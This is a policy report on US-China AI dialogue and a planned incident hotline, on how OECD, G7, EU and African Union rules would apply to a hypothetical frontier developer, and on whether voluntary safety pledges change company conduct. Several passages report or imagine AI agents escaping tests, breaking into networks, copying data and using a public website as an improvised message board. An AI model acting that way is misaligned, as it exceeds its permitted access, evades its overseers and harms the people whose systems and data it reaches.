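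Trump and Xi made the arrangement official later that week in Washington. They agreed on a regular dialogue and on the incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both published texts, which are almost identical but differ on the date of the next exchange, given as "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

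The American statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese statement calls them an "AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed on the American term, but China did not use it in its own statement. The difference does no harm yet, but it could if officials ever have to decide whether an ordinary piece of software falls under the agreement.

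### Whether the November round took place

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the AI talks.

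Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and no public report of one had appeared by early December.

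Officials may have met privately, or the governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of a new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. If AI officials had held a similar meeting, at least one government would probably have announced it to get the credit.

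By the American account, the two presidents reached a new understanding in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

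The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI is also much vaguer. Nobody has said which operations count as major, or whether a human is "involved" if an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets. Xi's published remarks about human control do not mention the military. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

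### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. After the New York talks, he told CNBC that he hoped to develop protocols for the main dangers. According to Now Finance, a Hong Kong news service, his examples were AI agents that run out of control and non-state groups, particularly in cyberspace.

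Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Engineers in China see an intruder working from American servers. They cannot tell whether the intrusion was caused by an accident, a criminal or the American military, and their government may have to decide how to respond before anyone finds out.

If the two governments had a working channel, the company would tell Washington, and an official there would contact a counterpart in Beijing. The official might explain that the agent had escaped from a test, and say which servers it was using and when the company expected to shut it down. The Chinese side could block those servers and wait. If the electricity failed anyway, Beijing would at least already know about the accident when it tried to work out the cause.

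AI accidents can already cross borders. OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally, which makes it easier for its government to accept that such an intrusion was an accident.

The warning in the electricity example depends on at least three government decisions: who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger a warning, and what either side should do after receiving one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on any of them.

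Staffing matters because whoever receives a warning needs to understand it and be able to reach someone senior at night. A treasury official, for example, may not be the best contact for a warning about a hacked power station.

It is harder to decide which incidents should trigger a notice. If the threshold is too low, the governments will send so many notices about minor intrusions that a serious one may go unread, and if it is too high, an official may spend crucial hours deciding whether an incident qualifies. The channel also depends on companies promptly telling their own authorities about incidents, because a government can't warn about an incident it doesn't know of.

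A government might not believe even a clear and timely warning. A rival that had launched a real cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, and there might be no quick way to check. Honest warnings also reveal to a rival which model failed and how. For both reasons, officials will be tempted to say little.

### What older hotlines suggest

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so they would have noticed a fault before a crisis.

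The closest precedent for AI incidents is probably a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The two governments settled most of the questions that are still open for AI.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A signed international agreement | Matching announcements by the two governments |
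| What triggers a warning | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
| How it travels | Mainly over the 1963 line | Not public |
| What follows | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | Not public |

Nuclear officials had an easier task in some ways, because governments owned all the weapons and knew where they were, and an accidental detonation is hard to confuse with anything else. Private companies run most advanced AI models, and people attack computer networks every day for ordinary reasons. A definition for AI might therefore have to rest on effects, such as damage to a hospital or a power grid, rather than on the type of technology.

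Experience between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but it is of little use if one government refuses to talk. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

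In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for a warning and a common idea of how to respond. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before they need a crisis line. Regular drills with invented incidents would cost little and quickly show whether anyone answers. ABC News reported that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. That arrangement might provide a model, or even staff, for an AI crisis line.

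### What each side wants

Bessent has given the fuller account of his government's aims. He wants to avoid shared dangers, prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems", compare methods of testing models, and keep humans in command. Before the New York talks, he said he expected to discuss both closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models are a natural subject for the two countries because Chinese developers make the best ones, and no government can recall a model once people have copied it.

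China has been less specific. Its summary of the September agreement mentions risks and benefits but not testing. A few days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese officials also stress that AI should be open and benefit everyone, which fits their objections to American limits on technology.

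Chinese researchers have gone into more detail. A Tsinghua expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects instead, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on imagined incidents, and work on common terms. Her list is close to Bessent's, so the two sides may have more to discuss than their official statements suggest.

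Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government wants to slow AI development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to raise the subject in September, and the heads of American AI companies had called for coordination on safety standards. The Trump administration rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown because it sees itself in a race with China. China's foreign ministry also rejected them and warned against spreading panic.

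The two governments disagree more about broader AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it doesn't require companies to change anything.

### Chips and copied models

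The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

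Bessent argued that competition over chips would not affect the understanding on military AI. He may be right, because a country can want a human in charge of its missiles without trusting its rival's trade policy. But he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials may therefore see the talks as a way to manage China's disadvantage.

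This tension is harder to contain because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules could strain it. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too, just when the two governments would have most reason to fear each other's intentions.

The United States and China also disagree over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended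 distillation as a standard technique that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

This dispute limits what the two sides can share. To compare safety tests properly, American experts would have to explain how their models behave under pressure, which would also help someone trying to copy them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. That would exclude some of the most valuable material, but the two sides could still share, for example, how to report an escaped agent, which would help a competitor very little.

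### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's most visible exchange with China on AI was the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The New Delhi declaration is the only one from a later summit that both countries supported.

The European Union raised AI with China slightly earlier, on 18 September 2023, when Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, met the vice premier Zhang Guoqing in Beijing as part of a regular dialogue on digital policy. The EU side explained its plans for the AI Act, but the meeting led to no joint commitment on AI. France went further on its own in May 2024, when President Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued a non-binding joint declaration on AI and its global governance.

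### Whether the summits led to these talks

The best argument for a link between the Bletchley Declaration and the US-China talks on AI is their timing. The two presidents agreed to hold the talks only two weeks after their governments had signed the declaration. Without it, officials might have spent the Geneva meeting arguing about whether the danger from AI was real.

Bessent's 2026 agenda includes loss of control, misuse in cybersecurity and testing before release, all of which also came up at Bletchley Park.

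The case against a link is stronger for the 2026 talks, which largely lack the three signs of influence used for the other agreements. The AI passages in the September announcements do not cite a summit. Neither government has said that the dialogue will use the International Network or the *International AI Safety Report*, although China nominated an expert to the report's panel. Mythos and the summer's escaped agents are a more recent explanation for the shared agenda. Bessent referred to the break-in at Hugging Face when he explained the emergency line.

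The Geneva talks came out of foreign and security policy, and they lapsed. Trade officials then started again under their own mechanism, with different people, and the Chinese commerce ministry called the result a first dialogue. The US administration had shown little interest in the earlier talks, so it is unlikely to have revived them out of commitment to the Bletchley Park process.

The summit may therefore have helped with the talks of 2023 and 2024, but the two leaders had many reasons of their own to discuss AI, and the summit's link to the 2026 talks is weak. That link could become stronger if the exchange on testing goes ahead. Treasury officials would need experts to help them compare methods for evaluating models, and the obvious American choice would be staff from CAISI, which takes part in the International Network.

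## One company and one serious incident under each set of rules

The talks between the United States and China have not yet changed what an AI company must do. Its duties depend on where it sells its products, and the OECD, G7, European Union and African Union give it very different instructions.

| | OECD AI Principles | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | AI Act | Continental AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
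| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in law; about 48 governments have made a political commitment | Nobody; developers may commit to it | Those who sell or use AI in the European Union, with exceptions | Nobody; it advises 55 member states |
| How precisely? | Broad aims | 11 actions and named risks, but no limits | Exact in places, vague for high-risk systems | Broad aims and a few dated steps |
| Who checks? | Governments, through surveys and reviews | Nobody checks the substance | The AI Office, national authorities and courts | The African Union, in a 2027 review |
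| What follows a breach? | Criticism at most | Removal from an OECD list | A fine of up to 7% of turnover, or an order to withdraw the product | Nothing |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The OECD's "nobody" could be disputed because governments that adhere to the principles promise to do their best to follow them, though no court can hold them to that promise. The African Union entry could be disputed because the Malabo Convention binds the states that ratify it, but that is a separate treaty, and Kenya had not ratified it by September 2026.

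The Hiroshima Code of Conduct is more precise than the OECD's text because it names dangers to test for, but it sets no limits, so a developer cannot tell in advance what would count as failure. The AI Act is precise in some places but not others. A developer can calculate whether training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations, but cannot yet look up how accurate a hiring tool has to be.

The row on checking may make the AI Act look stricter than it is, since the developer of a hiring tool will assess its own work under the Act too, although an authority can demand the documentation afterwards. The last row may understate the consequences of a false Hiroshima report. A company that misleads customers about its safety tests could face a claim under national consumer law, but it could face the same claim for a false advertisement.

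### Before the release

Suppose a developer in Seattle plans to release a frontier model in December 2026. Training the model took 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A retailer in Hamburg will build a customer service chatbot on the model. A software firm in Nairobi will use the model in a tool that screens job applicants for Kenyan employers and automatically rejects the weakest.

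Most of the developer's legal duties come from the sale in Germany, and the first arises well before the release. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually plan their computing months ahead, so the two weeks could begin before training starts.

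Because the developer is American, it must also appoint an authorised representative in Europe, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). It must meet the documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose AI models, and the extra testing and security duties for models with systemic risk.

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice must submit a report on it to the AI Office, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A developer that has not signed must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Neither needs the AI Office's approval to release the model.

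The Hamburg retailer must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. It could use the model to screen its own job applicants without meeting the high-risk rules, which do not apply to employment until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, its applicants depend mainly on older laws for protection, including EU limits on decisions made by software alone.

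The AI Act does little for applicants in Kenya. It does not cover a tool that a Kenyan firm sells only to Kenyan employers for use in Kenya. Even the risk assessment that Article 55 requires of the developer has to cover only systemic risks "at Union level". Kenyans may benefit indirectly, because the developer will probably sell the same tested model in both countries, but no European official has to ask whether the tool treats them fairly.

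In Kenya, the Nairobi firm and the employers must follow the Data Protection Act of 2019. Section 31 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Section 35 protects rejected job applicants, just as it would help a trader refused a loan by an app.

Kenya's AI bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) still described it as a proposal in June. The bill would treat hiring tools as high-risk. Chambers reports that providers and deployers would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights beforehand, and keep records for at least five years. Bowmans' *Kenya* (2026) says the bill would apply to any business operating AI systems in the country, including multinationals,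 so the Seattle developer might have duties there too.

Accounts of the bill differ on what it would make a crime, which matters a great deal to a small firm. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) reported in March that under a draft, anyone who deployed a high-risk system without a state commission's approval could face up to three years in prison. Chambers describes an offence of deploying such a system without the required assessments or precautions, punishable by up to two years. Both give the same maximum fine, 5 million shillings.

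Requiring approval in advance would be stricter than the AI Act. Section 33 of the Kenyan bill would also add a requirement that the AI Act lacks. Companies whose systems are likely to affect employment would have to assess the impact and reduce it, for instance by retraining workers, according to the legal analysis *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026).

The G7 and the OECD also set expectations for the developer, but these are voluntary. Under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the developer should run much the same tests as European law requires and publish the results.

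The G7 asks for more public disclosure in this case than the European Union does. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the EU Code of Practice must publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The OECD's due diligence guidance probably comes closest to making the developer consider the effects on people in Nairobi. A Kenyan trade union could complain to the American national contact point for the OECD's enterprise guidelines, and the contact point could offer mediation.

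The developer may ignore the Continental AI Strategy and the Malabo Convention, because both are for governments.

### When the agents break in

In this invented case, a customer gives the model's agents a routine software task in early 2027. The agents break into a storage company in Bremen and copy files, including CVs that the Nairobi firm keeps there. The developer finds the intrusion in its logs on Monday 1 March, before the storage company notices. A real break-in by AI agents happened in July 2026, weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

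If the law stays as it is, the duties to report look like this.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer, if the incident is "serious" | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The developer, if it has signed | The same authorities | Within five days of learning that its model was involved |
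| Hiroshima reporting framework | The developer, if it takes part | The public | At its next yearly update, if at all |
| OECD incident work | Nobody has to | The OECD collects press reports | No deadline |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act, section 43 | The Nairobi firm, if applicants face a real risk of harm | The Data Commissioner and the applicants | 72 hours for the Commissioner |
| Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, section 40 | The Nairobi firm, if the intrusion reaches its own network | A national committee on cybercrime | 24 hours |

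A signatory has until Saturday 6 March to send its first report. The report must include the dates of the incident, the victim and the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company notes in the report anything it does not yet know.

The developer can submit the full analysis of the cause later. It has to send an update at least every four weeks, so the next one would be due by 3 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

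The reporting deadlines in the EU Code of Practice vary with the type of harm. A developer has two days to report that its model caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because the attack can still be spreading while the company writes its report, and a quick warning could protect the next victim.

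For a developer that has not signed, the only stated deadline is "without undue delay". The AI Office could use the five days as a guide to what is reasonable, but the company could argue that its investigation needed longer.

### What counts as serious

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024)). Computer break-ins are not on this list, so the developer could argue that the incident was not serious because its agents copied some files and broke nothing. The AI Office could answer that exposing applicants' CVs breached data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right.

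The EU Code of Practice covers this case more directly because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category. A signatory must still decide whether its own breach was serious.

OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that the choice matters. It reported the July break-in to the AI Office. It did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Nor did it report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers disclosed that case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

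Euractiv thought OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That reading may be lawful, because the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to be reportable, but it leaves regulators dependent on a company's judgement of its own accidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

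In the Bremen case, the model was already on sale. If the agents had escaped from an internal test before release, the developer could have relied on the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, however, says that a provider should report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, so the developer could still argue that the exclusion applied.

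To make reporting less frightening, the Commission says in its guidance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also expects providers to record relevant information continuously, because evidence may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident.

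### How the news reaches Nairobi

Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires the developer to tell the Bremen storage company that somebody has broken into it. The AI Office will learn the company's name from the first report and could warn it, but neither text gives the company a right to a warning. This is a serious gap, because in the first days the company is the party that most needs to change its passwords.

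Kenyan law puts the reporting duties on the storage company that was broken into and its client in Nairobi. If the developer chooses to warn the storage company in Bremen on 2 March, that company should tell the Nairobi firm within 48 hours where practicable, since it handles the CVs on the firm's behalf. The Nairobi firm then has 72 hours to notify the Data Commissioner, which could be as late as 7 March. It must also write to the applicants within a reasonable period, so they could easily be the last to know. If the developer doesn't warn the storage company, none of these deadlines starts to run until someone there finds the intrusion.

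The cybercrime law sets the shorter deadline, but its 24 hours run from the attack itself, so a firm that discovers an intrusion two days later has already missed it. Neither Kenyan clause requires the Seattle developer to report its model's part in a break-in at another company.

The Hiroshima reporting framework would add little in such an emergency. Its first version covered incidents in at least three of its seven sections, according to Brookings, and version 2.0 still covers them. But the questions are about a company's practices, so the developer could truthfully answer in its next update that it has an incident response plan, without mentioning Bremen.

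The OECD's definitions could help people describe the event afterwards. They distinguish AI incidents, in which harm occurs, from AI hazards, which could lead to harm (The Living Library). The stolen CVs would probably make Bremen an incident. If the agents had looked for a way in and failed, it would have been a hazard. Formal reporting in the EU has no separate category for hazards. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must include relevant patterns in near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

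If Germany and Kenya both used the OECD's common reporting format, their officials could at least tell that they were dealing with the same break-in. If the storage company were Chinese, governments might also be able to warn each other through the planned incident channel.

### How far the questionnaire and the law overlap

A developer that has done all the work for the AI Act might ask how much of it can go into a Hiroshima report. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. It examined which questions cover the same matters as the European rules, and how closely the two match.

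Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter give the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. They report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the European rules, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly. The second figure is a share of the first, so it amounts to about 46% of the whole questionnaire:

0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

About 46 of every 100 questions match a European requirement at least in part. Another 34 or so address matters the European rules cover but match those rules less closely, and 20 fall outside the rules.

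Ségerie and Salter see the overlap as good for companies, which can reuse evidence instead of preparing it twice. This seems right for a company like the Seattle developer. If it has already documented how it tests whether its AI helps with hacking, it can use that documentation to answer the questions on identifying and evaluating risks.

The study's 80% is the share of the Hiroshima questionnaire that the European rules cover. The questionnaire could cover a much smaller share of the European rules, so completing a Hiroshima report does not mean a company has met 80% of its duties under the AI Act. It may not have notified the Commission, appointed a representative or sent the AI Office anything.

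The 58% also depends on judgement. A question about whether a company has an incident plan covers the same subject as a rule that it must report incidents within five days, but one reader might call this partial alignment and another might call it weak. If most of the partial matches are like this, companies will save less work than the figure suggests.

The questions outside the overlap probably come mostly from the later themes. The G7 asks what a developer does about climate change, health and education, and whether it supports digital literacy. The AI Act does not require a model developer to work on any of these, so the Seattle developer would have to write these answers from scratch, though they should be among the easier ones.

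Even where the content matches, companies may not be able to publish the same evidence. Under Article 55, the AI Office must keep trade secrets and other information it obtains confidential, whereas a Hiroshima report is public from the first day. A developer might give the AI Office a detailed account of how testers got past its safeguards, then reduce it to two sentences in the OECD questionnaire because the full version would help attackers.

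### Where only the force differs

The G7 and the European Union largely agree on how to build a frontier model responsibly. Both want the Seattle developer to have testers attack the model, assess whether it could help with weapons or hacking, protect its weights, and watch for misuse after release. The OECD's principles support the same aims in broader terms. A developer that already does all this would need to change little of its engineering to satisfy any of them, but European law would also require it to prove to an authority that it had done the work, and the authority could fine it for a false answer.

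The texts differ on other subjects. Only the AI Act prohibits particular uses, so an employer in Hamburg may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, however well it documents the system. The Act also has detailed rules for ordinary software in sensitive uses, whatever model it runs on. The G7 wrote its code for advanced systems, and the code gives much less guidance on simple programs, such as one that sorts CVs. The African Union wants governments to create datasets in African languages and train specialists, which the AI Act does not require of developers.

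Adding fines to the non-binding texts would not remove these differences. If the G7 made the Hiroshima Code of Conduct compulsory, the developer would have to share information about incidents, but the code does not say which official should receive it or by when, so lawmakers would first have to add those details. If the African Union made its strategy binding, most of the new duties would fall on governments such as Kenya's, and the Seattle developer could still leave Nairobi to hear about the break-in from Bremen.

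## Whether voluntary commitments change what companies do

A voluntary code's lack of penalties would hardly matter if developers followed it as carefully as they follow the law. Supporters of voluntary codes think publicity and peer pressure can produce much of that compliance. A company that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of customers, recruits and governments. Supporters also think governments can revise a code faster than a law.

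Supporters of legislation reply that companies keep such promises only while they are easy to keep. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, argues that without regulation, competition overrides safety, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments in Seoul but said they would need regulation to support them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

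To learn whether voluntary commitments change what companies do, researchers would have to find out whether companies kept their promises and whether they would have done the same things anyway. Most of the research deals only with the first question.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, work towards sharing information about dangers, and have testers attack their models.

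Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

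The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety.

The details fit the argument that companies are more likely to keep commitments that require little of them. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, which they could do by becoming members of a consortium run by the US government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government non-public information about their models.

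But cheap promises are also easier to observe. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on that commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a zero may mean that a company kept its promise and published nothing about it. (The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.)

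Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar measures, partly because those that make no images or audio received the points automatically.

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done without the pledges. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. It seems more likely that the July companies were already more careful than that signing early made them so. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

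### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is easier to check, because outsiders can look for the document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that published one and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

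IBM and Samsung published related documents, which METR lists separately. This probably explains why *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so the other nine companies' frameworks are better evidence of the summit's influence. Some of the nine might have published one anyway, but a common deadline and a public list of companies that missed it probably helped.

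Publishing a safety framework was the easiest of the Seoul commitments to meet. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks the commitments, judged that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met them. Signatories had also promised to set thresholds and conditions for halting development, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities and only eight had halting conditions.

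Researchers at SaferAI, another non-profit, examined the same 12 frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But they also find that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best version of each provision already found in any of the 12 frameworks. If peer pressure worked as well as its supporters hope, companies would have copied more from one another.

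Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so a company with a detailed framework would score well even if it ignored the framework, and one with a vague framework would score badly despite good practices. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

In one example from Stelling and colleagues, xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds and then released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. The researchers point out that outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company explains what it changed and why.

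### What the newest indexes add

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

According to the index, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now make their precautions depend on what competitors do, a condition not in the Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

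Four of the leading companies weakened their promise to pause as their models became more capable. This is the strongest evidence for the view that companies keep promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice, since a pause would be a far greater sacrifice for a leading developer than publishing a report or joining a consortium.

However, companies have sometimes accepted costs that no law required. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from unrestricted release. Neither decision clearly resulted from a pledge to a government, but both suggest that companies sometimes give up money for safety.

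The index has weaknesses. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. They relied mostly on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, so its low grades in that area do not independently confirm SaferAI's scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the previous edition to 40. The researchers had added indicators and companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked near the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for the top.

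Publicity may set a minimum standard for companies that care about their ranking. It had little visible effect on xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives.

| What researchers scored | Companies | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
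| White House pledges, to the end of 2024 | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Mean 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Text of safety frameworks, 2025 | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Transparency, 2025 | 13 | IBM, 95 | Mean 40 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Safety practices, to June 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral AI, F |

The percentages and grades are not comparable between rows, because the researchers asked different questions.

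### Whether binding rules do better

A specific legal order can clearly change what a company does, as when Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 to comply with an American directive. The effect of a general duty is harder to show, particularly in the European Union, where the AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models until August 2026.

The companies' own documents provide some early evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it is unlikely to have written without the AI Act and a Californian law. The framework refers to both laws and describes how staff should identify serious incidents and report them to authorities within the legal deadlines.

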